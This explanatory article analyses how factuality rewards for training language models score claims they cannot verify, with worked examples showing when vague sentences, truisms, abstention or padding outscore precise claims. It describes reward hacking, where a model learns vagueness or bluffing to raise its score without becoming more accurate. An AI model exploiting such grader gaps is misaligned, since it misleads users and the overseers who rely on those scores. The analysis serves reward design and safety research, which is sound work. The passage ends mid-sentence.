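# How factuality rewards treat claims they cannot check, and when that rewards vagueness

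## What a factuality reward does with a statement it cannot resolve

A factuality reward is a score used to train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A program computes the score by checking the factual claims in the model's answer against evidence such as web pages, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that such models write fluently and confidently. In mathematics or programming, a machine can often check an answer by comparing a number or running the code. There is no such test for a paragraph about someone's life, which may contain thirty claims, including some that nobody could ever check.

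FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, three evaluation methods from 2023 and 2024, break an answer into short claims and check them one at a time. Researchers first used this procedure to measure models and later turned it into a reward. Any such reward needs a rule for claims that the check finds neither true nor false. These rules differ a good deal, and the choice of rule affects whether a model gains by being vague.

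### From an answer to a number

Suppose a user asks about Ilse Brandvoort, an invented botanist, and the model answers:

> Ilse Brandvoort was a botanist from Haarlem. She opened the town's fern garden in 1894 and ran it with her sister Clara until she died in 1912. In 1903 she sold 212 pressed ferns to a collector in Ghent. Her work influenced later botanists. Her drawings are the loveliest of their time.

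A claim extractor, usually a second language model, splits this into separate claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone: "it" becomes "the fern garden". A search tool then looks for evidence. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use the claim itself as a Google query and keep up to ten results. Finally a verifier, again usually a language model, compares the claim with the evidence and labels it. For the invented answer the outcome might look like this:

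| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Brandvoort was a botanist. | An encyclopedia entry agrees. | supported |
| Ilse Brandvoort came from Haarlem. | The same entry agrees. | supported |
| Ilse Brandvoort opened Haarlem's fern garden in 1894. | A newspaper reports the opening in 1897. | contradicted |
| Ilse Brandvoort ran the fern garden with her sister Clara until she died in 1912. | Clara died in 1912, Ilse in 1930. | unresolved (ambiguous) |
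| Ilse Brandvoort sold 212 pressed ferns to a collector in Ghent in 1903. | Nothing turns up. | unresolved (no evidence) |
| Ilse Brandvoort's work influenced later botanists. | Several pages praise her work; none names a botanist who used it. | unresolved (too general) |
| Ilse Brandvoort's drawings are the loveliest of their time. | The extractor leaves this out, so no search takes place. | unresolved (not a factual claim) |

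The program then combines the labels into one number. A common choice is factual precision, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims scored. Here, six claims reach the verifier and two are supported, so precision is 2/6. If the program also leaves the three unresolved claims out of the count, the same answer scores 2/3.

Rewriting a claim can change what the reward measures. To make the claim about 1912 stand alone, an extractor should replace "she" with a name. The claim is true if it picks Clara and false if it picks Ilse, and either way the score depends on a sentence the model never wrote. The extractor in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) copies claims word for word because a paraphrase may silently correct an error. But copied claims can be hard to check, since a search for "ran it with her sister" will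 find very little. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with GPT-5, describes a compromise. The extractor replaces pronouns, but the fact-checking model also sees the full answer and is told not to count an error when the evidence contradicts only the rewritten claim.

### From a number to a trained model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and the reward is the number that training is meant to raise. Researchers use the reward in two main ways.

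Offline preference training uses a fixed set of answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and scored their factual precision. They then picked the pair with the widest gap in precision, provided the two answers were similar in length. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

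In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers as it trains, and the program scores each one immediately. Chen and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy generates several answers to the same question (four in their runs). Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. This requires fast checking, so the Meta group cut the time per answer from about two minutes in the original VeriScore program to under five seconds in its own version.

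Both methods usually include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the reward while keeping the policy close to a reference model. The penalty limits how far the policy can move towards strange text that happens to score well, but it does not remove the incentive to produce it.

That incentive makes unresolved statements matter more in training than in evaluation. Miscounting vague claims in an evaluation makes the score somewhat inaccurate. In online training, the policy produces thousands of answers, and if vaguer answers tend to score above the group average, training will favour vague wording whether or not anybody intended it. This is called reward hacking: the measured reward rises without an improvement in the result it was meant to measure.

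### Why a statement stays unresolved

Some statements are unverifiable. They make no factual claim, so no evidence could show them to be true or false. Examples include praise, advice, fiction, and a simile that Song and colleagues quote, which compares the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape.

An ambiguous statement has two or more readings, and one may be true while another is false. The sentence about the year 1912 is ambiguous. A death notice shows whether each reading is true, but it doesn't show which sister the sentence refers to, so the sentence remains unresolved.

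Other claims are too general to check. Song and colleagues had people verify claims by hand, including one that a systematic review of sex differences in the reinforcing effects of nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019. Despite these details, the claim did not identify the review, and the annotators could not confirm it.

The last group is inconclusive claims, which can be checked in principle but for which the search finds nothing decisive. One example from the same study is the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the search results mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, but the claim may well be true.

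Adding detail helps a claim that is too general but tends to hurt one that lacks evidence. A name or a date would make the nicotine claim checkable. A claim about an obscure subject becomes harder to support with each added detail, because Song and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. An old auction notice might support "Ilse Brandvoort sold some ferns", but the number 212, the year and the city of Ghent each need their own evidence.

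Unresolved claims are common. In the hand-checked sample of 320 claims, the annotators found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive, or fifteen inconclusive claims for each contradicted one. The annotators worked from Google search results in 2024, and a verifier that can open pages and search repeatedly would presumably settle more claims. But if the ratio is at all similar, how a reward treats inconclusive claims affects the score far more than how it treats contradicted ones.

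Sometimes a factuality reward cannot resolve a statement because its search fails. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reproduction study, describes this problem in KnowRL, a reinforcement learning method whose factuality term retrieves Wikipedia pages by title. Open-ended questions do not come with a page title, so the term provided no signal on those prompts.

### Vagueness and its neighbours

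A vague statement conveys little because it would be true in so many different situations. Unlike the ambiguous sentence about 1912, "Her work influenced later botanists" has only one reading, but almost any career would make it true. The verifier may leave it unresolved, as in the table. A lenient verifier might equally treat pages that praise her work as support and label the claim true.

A truism, such as "Ilse Brandvoort was a person", is almost certain to be true of any subject of its kind. The verifier easily confirms it, and it counts as much as a supported date that was hard to get right. Song and colleagues' annotators complained that the older SAFE method extracted both trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number", and vague ones, such as "All My Sons has key themes".

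Hedging adds a mark of uncertainty to a claim that may be precise, as in "she may have opened the garden in 1894". If the extractor removes "may have", the verifier checks an unhedged claim, which the newspaper contradicts. If the extractor keeps those words, hardly any evidence could count against the claim.

Abstention means saying openly that one does not know. "I do not know when the garden opened" is a claim about the model, so a web search cannot test it. When OpenAI evaluated models without web access, it addressed this problem by telling the extractor to ignore remarks such as "no reliable information is available" and telling the fact-checker never to mark them as errors. It also warned the fact-checker that the extractor might have turned a remark about the model's knowledge into a claim about the topic.

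An answer that only abstains contains no claims to score, so the reward's designers must decide what score it gets. The factuality term of Chen and colleagues divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, where the added one prevents division by zero. An answer that only abstains therefore scores 0/(0+1) = 0 on that term, the same as an answer in which every claim is false.

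### Drop, neutral score, penalty or pass

A reward can treat an unresolved statement in four ways.

A factuality reward can leave a statement it cannot resolve out of the calculation. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes a reinforcement learning method that filters out sentences without valid factual statements before any checking starts. The model being trained extracts the statements itself, so it helps determine which of its own sentences can be checked.

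A factuality reward can give a statement it cannot resolve a neutral score, for instance 0 where a supported claim earns +1 and a contradicted one −1. *FARCA* (2026) does something similar for a whole passage. Its reward averages over the verifiable facts in the model's written reasoning and is 0 when there are none. Whether a zero is neutral in practice depends on how the other answers score. In a GRPO group whose other answers average below zero, an answer with nothing checkable in it scores above the group average.

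A factuality reward can penalise a statement it cannot resolve. Song and colleagues penalise inconclusive claims by merging them with contradicted ones into a single "unsupported" category, because direct contradictions were so rare. *MARCH* (2026) penalises more heavily, since any discrepancy between the extracted claims and a check against the documents counts against the entire answer. If missing information counts as a discrepancy, one detail the documents happen not to mention is penalised as heavily as a fabrication.

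The reward can also let the statement pass. The verifier in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) checks only for contradictions between the answer and the retrieved documents, so it does not penalize the opinion about the drawings, the remark about influence or the untraceable sale of ferns.

A pipeline that extracts claims has to make this choice twice, first when the extractor selects which claims to pass on and again when the verifier cannot resolve one. The two choices can differ. Song and colleagues, for example, drop opinions at extraction but penalise inconclusive claims at verification. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies a penalty earlier by having a language model judge whether each claim is verifiable and making the share of verifiable claims part of the reward. Under that rule the compliment to Ilse Brandvoort's drawings would lower the reward, whereas it carries no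 penalty under VeriScore.

There is no sharp line between the two decisions, and vague statements can fall on either side. One extractor might discard "Her work influenced later botanists" as too vague to check, while another might pass it to the verifier, which might then find it inconclusive. In VeriScore, the sentence isn't penalized in the first case but lowers precision in the second, so a model's reward for the same words can depend on the extractor's judgement.

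### What OpenAI and Meta disclose

Chen and colleagues published their claim-level reward in full, including the formula and training code. They count claims with VeriScore, so an inconclusive claim adds to the total but not to the supported count, and the reward therefore penalizes it. But they trained a research model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the study does not show how Meta trains its products.

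OpenAI describes claim-level grading in detail, but as an evaluation method rather than a reward. In the GPT-5 card's tests on public prompts, the company's o3 model lists the factual claims in a response, leaving out fiction and anything off topic. Other instances of o3 then check the claims in batches of ten, with at most three web searches per claim, and label each one "true", "false" or "unsure". "Unsure" covers both ambiguous claims and inconclusive evidence. OpenAI does not explain in the section on hallucinations or the appendix with the grading prompts how "unsure" claims affect the published error rate. This could matter because with 5 false claims and 20 unsure ones out of 100, the error rate is 5% if the unsure claims stay in the total, 6.25% if they are excluded, and 25% if they count as errors.

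OpenAI also doesn't say in the card whether it used this grader, or anything like it, as a reward. It says that reducing hallucinations was a focus of training, but doesn't give the training signal. The omission is noticeable because OpenAI says elsewhere in the card that it used a score for sycophancy (flattering or over-agreeable answers) as a reward.

One chart for GPT-5, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives a rough check on detail by including the number of correct claims per response. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for o3, but correct claims per response fell from 7.7 to 7.2. For gpt-5-main, 9.6% were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, and correct claims fell from 6.8 to 5.9. Fewer correct claims could mean tighter answers or less informative ones, and the chart omits unresolved claims, which might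 help distinguish the two.

OpenAI's 2026 documents add little on this point. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, uses a grader with web access to measure the share of claims with errors and the share of responses with at least one error. It does not mention claims that the grader could not settle. The corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the newer flagship model, drops the claim-level figure. It reports how often the model makes any error in conversations where users had flagged a factual error, and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI reports substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. However, a vaguer answer has less room for error, and the section does not report the number of correct claims alongside the improvement.

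## When a vague statement scores better than a precise one: a worked example

A vaguer answer gives a verifier less to contradict, but whether it scores higher than a precise one also depends on how much credit an unresolved claim receives and how likely the precise version was to pass verification. The following calculation uses illustrative numbers to show when the vaguer answer scores higher.

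Suppose the model has written a longer answer about Ilse Brandvoort, the invented botanist. Its ten scored claims earn 8 points in total, so its factual precision is 0.8. The model can stop there or add one more sentence. A precise one would be "In 1903 she sold 212 pressed ferns to a collector in Ghent." A vague one would be "She played a part in the plant trade of her day." A truism would be "She was a person."

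### The break-even credit

A supported claim earns 1 point, a contradicted claim earns 0, and an unresolved claim earns some credit v between 0 and 1. Precision P is F/T, where F is the total number of points and T is the number of scored claims. The verifier finds support for the precise sentence with probability q, finds a contradiction with probability d, and leaves the sentence unresolved with probability 1 − q − d.

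On average the precise sentence earns q + (1 − q − d)v points. The vague sentence earns v, if we assume for now that it always stays unresolved. Either sentence raises the number of scored claims to T + 1, so the one with more expected points gives the higher precision. The vague one wins when

> v > q + (1 − q − d)v

Moving the v terms to one side gives v(q + d) > q, and therefore

> v > q/(q + d)

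The right-hand side is the chance that the verifier finds the precise claim supported, given that it reaches a verdict. The chance of no verdict cancels out because both sentences score v in that case. A claim with q = 0.03 and d = 0.01 therefore has the same break-even credit as one with q = 0.3 and d = 0.1, although the verifier will reach a verdict on it only a tenth as often.

If unresolved claims count as false, v is 0 and the vague sentence can never score higher, provided the precise one has any chance of support. If they count as true, v is 1 and the vague sentence scores higher whenever the precise one could be contradicted. Half credit, which is the same as scoring 0 on a scale from −1 to +1, is more appealing because the vague sentence then scores higher exactly when d is larger than q. It seems right for a model to be vague about something it would more often get wrong than right,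 so a reward that sometimes favours vagueness isn't necessarily faulty.

Dropping an unresolved claim from the count is equivalent to setting v = P, since a claim that earned P points would also leave precision unchanged: (F + P)/(T + 1) = P. The break-even point therefore depends on the rest of the answer. With q = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the vague sentence scores better when P is above 0.75. It has a slight advantage in an answer with a precision of 0.8, but in an otherwise similar answer with a precision of 0.6, the precise sentence wins by 0.605 to 0.600. So dropping unresolved claims encourages vagueness most in answers that are already accurate.

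### The example in numbers

With F = 8, T = 10, q = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the expected precision after each choice is as follows.

| Treatment of unresolved claims | Precise sentence | Vague sentence | Silence | Truism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (v = 0) | 0.755 | 0.727 | 0.800 | 0.818 |
| Half credit (v = 0.5) | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.818 |
| Pass (v = 1) | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.818 |
| Drop at extraction and at verification | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.818 |
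| Drop at extraction, penalty at verification | 0.755 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.818 |

Under the penalty, the precise sentence adds 0.3 points on average, so the average score is 8.3/11, or 0.755. Dropping at both stages gives an average score of 0.3 × 9/11 + 0.1 × 8/11 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.798.

Passing is the only treatment in the table under which the precise sentence scores higher than silence, and the vague sentence scores higher still. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a similar rule in one of its comparison rewards, which is the percentage of claims that no evidence contradicts. A labelling prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) gives a more explicit case with the rule "Wrong-but-vague is NOT a hallucination". Under this prompt, a vague answer can count as incorrect, but it is a hallucination only if it explicitly contradicts the reference answer or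 contains a specific false detail. This distinction is reasonable for sorting errors into types, but if it were used as a training penalty, a model could avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by removing the details.

Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *FactBench* from prompts that tend to draw false or unverifiable content out of language models. They ranked candidate prompts by a hallucination score, which adds the number of unsupported claims to half the number of undecidable ones and divides the sum by the square root of the number of verifiable claims. They give undecidable claims half weight because such a claim may be accurate but lack context, may be beyond the reach of current web searches, or may combine real facts in a plausible way that nobody can check.

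If two of the ten claims about Ilse Brandvoort are unsupported, the answer has a hallucination score of 0.632, where lower is better. Adding the truism lowers the score to 0.603, while adding the precise sentence raises it to 0.724 and adding the vague one raises it to 0.754. The order is the same as in the half-credit row of the table. But the square root makes it harder for an extra claim to improve the score. The claim must lose less than about 0.1 points on average, compared with 0.2 under plain precision. This matters little for choosing prompts, the score's original purpose, but if the score were used as a reward, it would push a model harder towards leaving claims out.

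### Silence, truisms and obscure truths

Adding a claim raises precision only if the claim scores higher, on average, than the claims already there. Under the penalty, this means that q, the claim's chance of being supported, must exceed P, the answer's current precision. The fern sentence has a 30% chance of support in an answer that averages 80%, so the model scores higher by leaving it out.

Under the penalty, the chance of contradiction, d, has no effect on the score, because the expected precision is (F + q)/(T + 1). Suppose the sale happened, and the model learned of it from an auction catalogue that search engines rarely find. The claim then has a 30% chance of support and no chance of contradiction. It scores 0.755, the same as a guess that evidence supports 30% of the time and contradicts the other 70%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that VeriScore gives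 a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one. In training, this penalizes obscure truths, probably often, since inconclusive claims are so common.

Raising v reduces the penalty for claims the verifier cannot check, but it also makes the vague sentence more attractive. In the example, the precise sentence beats silence only if v is above 0.833 and beats the vague sentence only if v is below 0.75, so no value satisfies both. In general, a suitable value exists only if q/(q + d) is larger than P. This means the precise claim must be more reliable, when the verifier can settle it, than the rest of the answer. If the chance of contradiction fell from 0.1 to 0.05, any v between 0.77 and 0.857 would put the precise sentence ahead of both alternatives. That range is narrow and would be different for another claim.

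The truism scores 0.818 under every treatment, because the verifier supports it and its credit never depends on v. The penalty therefore removes the gain from uncheckable statements but not from easily checked ones like the truism. Which statements count as uncheckable also depends on the verifier. So far the vague sentence has always stayed unresolved, but a lenient verifier might accept it. Under the penalty, the vague sentence beats the precise one whenever its chance of support is higher than q. If that chance is 40%, the vague sentence scores 0.764 and the precise one 0.755.

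Chen and colleagues explain that precision favours short answers because a model can state one correct fact far more easily than fifty without a mistake, yet both answers have perfect precision. Their factuality term adds one to the denominator, which helps a little, since one correct claim then scores 1/2 and fifty score 50/51. In the example, this also reduces the credit an eleventh claim needs to avoid lowering the score from 0.8 to 0.727, since (8 + 0.727)/12 is about 8/11. The fern sentence is still far below that threshold, so adding it lowers the score, while adding the truism still raises it.

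How to score an answer with no claims is a matter of convention, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* shows how much the choice can matter. One of the trained models gave such short answers to general instructions that they averaged 0.1 claims each. Its average precision was 0.101 when answers without claims scored zero, and 0.781 when they were excluded. A reward that excluded them would create an incentive to say almost nothing.

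Adding up points instead of averaging them changes the comparison with silence. If supported claims earn +1, contradicted claims −1 and unresolved claims 0, the precise fern sentence adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 on average, so it now beats both the vague sentence and silence, which add nothing. But each truism adds a full point, so the model can raise its total by writing as many as the length limit allows.

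The method in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* addresses both truisms and unresolved statements. Its "Vague" label covers any statement that the reference documents leave unsettled, including precise ones. Such statements receive a negative reward, as false ones do. If the penalty were −0.5 on the scale above, the fern sentence would earn 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1, and silence would again be better. To counter this, the method also rates each statement's informativeness from 1 to 5. The rating scales the reward for truth, so "she was a person" should earn less than a date. A separate bonus grows with the number and informativeness of the statements in a sentence, though more slowly as they accumulate. The scaling and the bonus both depend on good ratings, which the policy itself supplies.

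### When the extractor and the verifier apply different rules

The last row of the table follows VeriScore's rules. If the extractor discards the vague sentence, the answer's score stays at 0.800. The precise sentence reaches the verifier, is usually judged inconclusive, and lowers the expected score to 0.755. The vague sentence's advantage of 0.045 is larger than in any other row.

The extractor will not always discard the vague sentence. When it keeps it, the verifier finds the sentence inconclusive and the score falls to 0.727, below that of the precise sentence. The vague sentence has the higher average score if the extractor discards it more than q/P of the time, which here is 37.5%.

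The incentive also works against the purpose of the extraction rule. Song and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising models unfairly for content that is not a factual claim, such as an example or a hypothetical. This makes sense for evaluation, but a model in training can learn to rephrase its riskier claims as the kind of sentence the extractor ignores.

### What a quality judge adds

When the reward drops unresolved claims, including the vague sentence scores the same as leaving it out, so any other part of the reward can decide between them. The reward that Chen and colleagues designed adds a bonus if a language model rates the answer higher than one from a reference model. If an extra sentence makes that bonus even slightly more likely, including the vague sentence scores higher on average than leaving it out.

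The bonus could also favour the precise sentence, which tells the reader more. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the fern sentence would overcome its 0.045 disadvantage under VeriScore's rules if it raised the chance of winning the comparison by 5 percentage points more than the vague sentence did. But a judge may reward fullness more than accuracy. In one example from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, correcting a factual error raised a judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, and the paper concludes that the judge gave more weight to broad coverage than to correctness. This is weak evidence, because it is a single example and the judge rated answers individually, whereas Chen and colleagues use a comparison. Still, it is a reason not to rely on the judge to distinguish useful detail from padding.

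A relevance judge could also discourage truisms and true statements about something else, if it is given enough weight. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scored biographies with the Chen reward, including the relevance term, and found that the reward still rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, because the factuality term outweighed the relevance term.

### All-or-nothing rewards

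Some rewards score the whole answer instead of averaging over claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a reward of 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction anywhere in the answer and 0 otherwise. If claims fail independently of one another, adding the fern sentence to the answer about Ilse Brandvoort multiplies its chance of earning the 1 by 1 − d, or 0.9. Adding the vague sentence, the truism or nothing leaves that chance unchanged.

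If the verifier instead had to find support for every claim, the fern sentence would multiply the chance by q, or 0.3, and two such sentences would multiply it by 0.09. A vague sentence would reduce the chance to zero if it reached the verifier and stayed unresolved, but would again have no effect on it if the extractor discarded the sentence.

The study defines a correct answer as one in which evidence supports all the information, but its verifier checks only for contradictions. The figure for the fern sentence is 0.3 under the definition and 0.9 under the verifier's check. The looser check makes the reward usable for long answers about obscure subjects, since one missing web page no longer ruins an otherwise good answer. But it never rewards including the fern sentence, which can at best avoid lowering the reward, as can "I don't know".

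Small risks add up quickly under such a reward. Ten claims, each with a 10% chance of contradiction, leave a 35% chance of a clean answer, and twenty leave 12%. These figures probably overstate the pressure to be brief, because errors tend to come in clusters. If the model has the wrong year for the opening of the fern garden, it may also give the wrong age for Ilse at the opening and the wrong number of years she ran it. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* calls this the snowball effect. If five claims are always right or wrong together, the details that follow from the year add no risk beyond its own 10%. The chance of a clean answer is then 90%, compared with 59% for five independent claims.

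### From one sentence to a training run

In the calculation, q and d are the chances of getting a label, which may not match the truth or even the evidence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that two of its researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. If those rates held for claims like the fern sale, VeriScore would reject 70 out of 100, and about 25 of those rejections would be mistakes. The labels also depend on which evidence is used. Passages from a person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the biographical claims that a web search had supported. A drop of that size would reduce q from 0.3 to 0.12. If d stayed the same, the break-even credit would fall from 0.75 to 0.55, and the vague statement would score better under more rules.

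The calculation also holds these chances fixed, whereas training can change them. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a similar choice in training runs. In one of their tasks, a model sees a short Python program and judges whether it works. The answer "correct" always earns a reward b, because tests cannot prove a program right. The answer "buggy" must come with an input that makes the program fail, and it earns r if an automatic check confirms the failure. If the model's attempts to find a failing input for a buggy program succeed with chance p, bluffing by answering "correct" earns more on average when b is greater than pr. With r set to 1, this matches the comparison between the vague and the precise sentence, where v is the guaranteed reward and q/(q + d) is the chance of success.

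The simple comparison predicted the runs' outcomes well. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics. No run collapsed, which they define as falling to 20% or fewer honest answers, if honesty initially had the higher expected reward. Some runs survived even though bluffing initially had a slightly higher reward. On one set of logic puzzles, where the expected reward for honesty started 5% below the reward for bluffing, the share of honest answers fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The model's success rate on honest attempts rose from 0.77 to about 0.86 during those runs, enough to give honesty the higher expected reward. In control runs, honest answers received a random reward with the same starting average, so improvement didn't raise the reward, and honesty collapsed every time.

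The fern sentence is in a similar position under a dropping rule, where its threshold, q/(q + d), is 0.75 and the credit is 0.8. If training reduced the chance of contradiction from 0.1 to 0.07, the threshold would rise to 0.81 and the precise sentence would win. The reduction would have to come before the model stopped writing such sentences. It may also be harder to achieve than with logic puzzles, where the model can get better at the task itself. A reward cannot easily teach a model new facts about an obscure botanist, although it can teach the model which poorly learned facts to leave out.

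A model can also apply what it learns from one prompt to others. Learning to answer "correct" on working programs made a coding model more likely to give that answer on buggy programs too. In one setting where honesty earned a 25% higher reward than bluffing, the model identified only 26% of buggy programs after ten steps. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the working programs from training, it identified 92%, but by step 30 it was calling every working program buggy. Something similar could happen with vagueness. A general answer is the right one for many questions, and a model that learns to give general answers to those may also give them where it knows the details. This remains an analogy, because the experiments used small models and two clear-cut verdicts.

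Training can only reinforce what the policy writes. With eight answers per group, as in the runs by Bottman and Oblomkov, a vague phrasing that appears in 1% of answers turns up in about 8% of groups, and the other groups give no training signal about it. Under dropping, the vague sentence leads the precise one by only 0.002, while the precise sentence's own score changes by 0.09 depending on whether the verifier supports or contradicts it. It would take many samples to detect so small an advantage. The truism's lead over saying nothing is ten times larger and varies much less.

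How far training exploits a reward gap also depends on β, the coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of choosing one answer over another equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(reward gap/β). For the gap of 0.002, a β of 0.001 multiplies the odds of the vague version by about 6, and a β of 0.003 by less than 2. For the truism against silence, even a β of 0.003 multiplies the odds by more than 400. Real runs stop before the optimum, and many rescale rewards within each group, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports very short, uninformative answers at a β of 0.001 but not at 0.003.

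## FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore: from checking every statement to checking only verifiable ones

The scoring rules in the worked example come from FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, which differ in the statements they check. FActScore checks every statement in an answer. SAFE first removes statements that look irrelevant, and VeriScore leaves out statements that make no factual claim.

### FActScore: everything counts

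In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people. Annotators broke each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. Other annotators compared every fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it "supported", "not-supported" or "irrelevant". A model's FActScore is its average factual precision over the prompts it answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

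FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because their statements are specific rather than vague, and warn against using the metric on nuanced or debatable text. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same assumption and scoring method.

Even biographies contain vague statements. The instructions tell annotators to label a fact "Not-supported" if Wikipedia contradicts it or if nobody can verify it from Wikipedia, but to count a subjective statement as supported if it is reasonable in light of the article. For example, an annotator who isn't sure that *Parasite* was an actor's most important breakthrough should accept the claim if the film was at least one of the important ones. A vague statement can therefore earn a full point if it is a judgement that fits the article, but it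 earns nothing if the article doesn't address it.

Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's not-supported facts to see what was wrong with them. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13. Another seven could be identified as errors only by reading the whole page, often because the page would have mentioned the fact if it were true. One of these was the claim that Kang Ji-hwan had given money to various charities, which his page doesn't mention. Five more were subjective, including a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman that PerplexityAI had copied from Wikipedia. About a fifth of the annotators' disagreements concerned subjective facts.

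The "irrelevant" label covers facts unrelated to the biography's subject and facts that depend on another fact that is unsupported. For example, a biography of Ylona Garcia said she had appeared in a particular television programme. The annotators found no support for this, so they labelled the separate fact that the programme is a TV show irrelevant, whether or not it was true. Irrelevant facts lower the score because they count towards the total. They must do so, because the published label shares reproduce the scores only if these facts are included. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%.

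Refusals, by contrast, do not count against a model, because Min and colleagues removed them before scoring. This helped ChatGPT, which declined to answer 14.2% of the prompts. It scored 58.3%, but would have scored 50.0% if each refusal had counted as zero. A model can therefore raise its FActScore by refusing to write about obscure people, for whom ChatGPT's precision fell as low as 16%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the metric does not penalise frequent abstention or short answers, and recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts next to the score. For instance, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37.

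Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. InstructGPT extracts the facts, and another language model reads Wikipedia passages and labels each fact true or false. There is no third label, so even a vague fact is labeled true or false.

The examples in the extraction prompt show how much depends on the way sentences are split. One example is a sentence about a successful producer and engineer who worked with Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift. The prompt splits it into ten facts, including "He is successful" and "Taylor Swift is an artist". A vague compliment and three truisms each count as much as a collaboration.

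Another example splits one clause about the astronaut Michael Collins into five overlapping facts, from "Collins became an astronaut" to his selection by NASA in 1963 as part of the third group. If only the year were wrong, four of the five would still be true. Splitting a detailed sentence this way reduces the penalty for a single mistake. The sentence about Ilse Brandvoort's ferns might earn a point for "She sold ferns" even if nothing supported the number 212. The worked example treated that sentence as a single claim, so it could not earn partial credit.

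### SAFE: repair the reference, then test for relevance

FActScore's extractor leaves pronouns in the facts it produces, such as "His notable film credits include The Game." This works when the verifier looks only at one person's Wikipedia article. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) searches Google instead, so pronouns have to be replaced with the person's name.

As Song and colleagues describe it, SAFE takes FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and adds two steps. A language model rewrites each claim to replace vague references, then decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check. SAFE then labels each remaining claim as supported or unsupported. An opinion that passes the relevance check still goes to the verifier, which will probably find no support for it.

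When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims. They judged 58% of the removed claims to be relevant. The rest were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or were not claims at all. In one case, a person asked what beautifully decorated castles looked like inside, and the check discarded the construction dates that the answer gave for Castello Maniace.

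Five texts are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. In training, mistakenly dropping a date could leave a supported claim uncounted if the date is correct, or hide an error if it is wrong.

### F1@K: a target for the number of supported claims

SAFE also introduced a score that addresses FActScore's bias towards short answers. Let C be the number of claims in an answer, S the number of supported ones, and K a target that the evaluator chooses. Then

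> precision P = S/C
>
> recall R = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K
>
> F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. An answer with no supported claims scores zero, even if it is a refusal, which FActScore would ignore.

The answer about Ilse Brandvoort has ten claims, eight of them supported, so its precision is 0.8. With a target of K = 20, its recall is 8/20 = 0.4 and its F1@K is 0.533. With K = 8, its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.889. The next table gives the expected score after one more sentence is added. As before, the precise sentence about the fern sale has a 30% chance of being supported, and an inconclusive claim counts as unsupported.

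| Added sentence | K = 20 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.889 |
| Vague, discarded by the extractor | 0.533 | 0.889 |
| Vague, checked and found inconclusive | 0.516 | 0.842 |
| Precise | 0.535 | 0.859 |
| Truism | 0.581 | 0.900 |

While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(C + K). An extra claim with chance q of support then raises the expected score if

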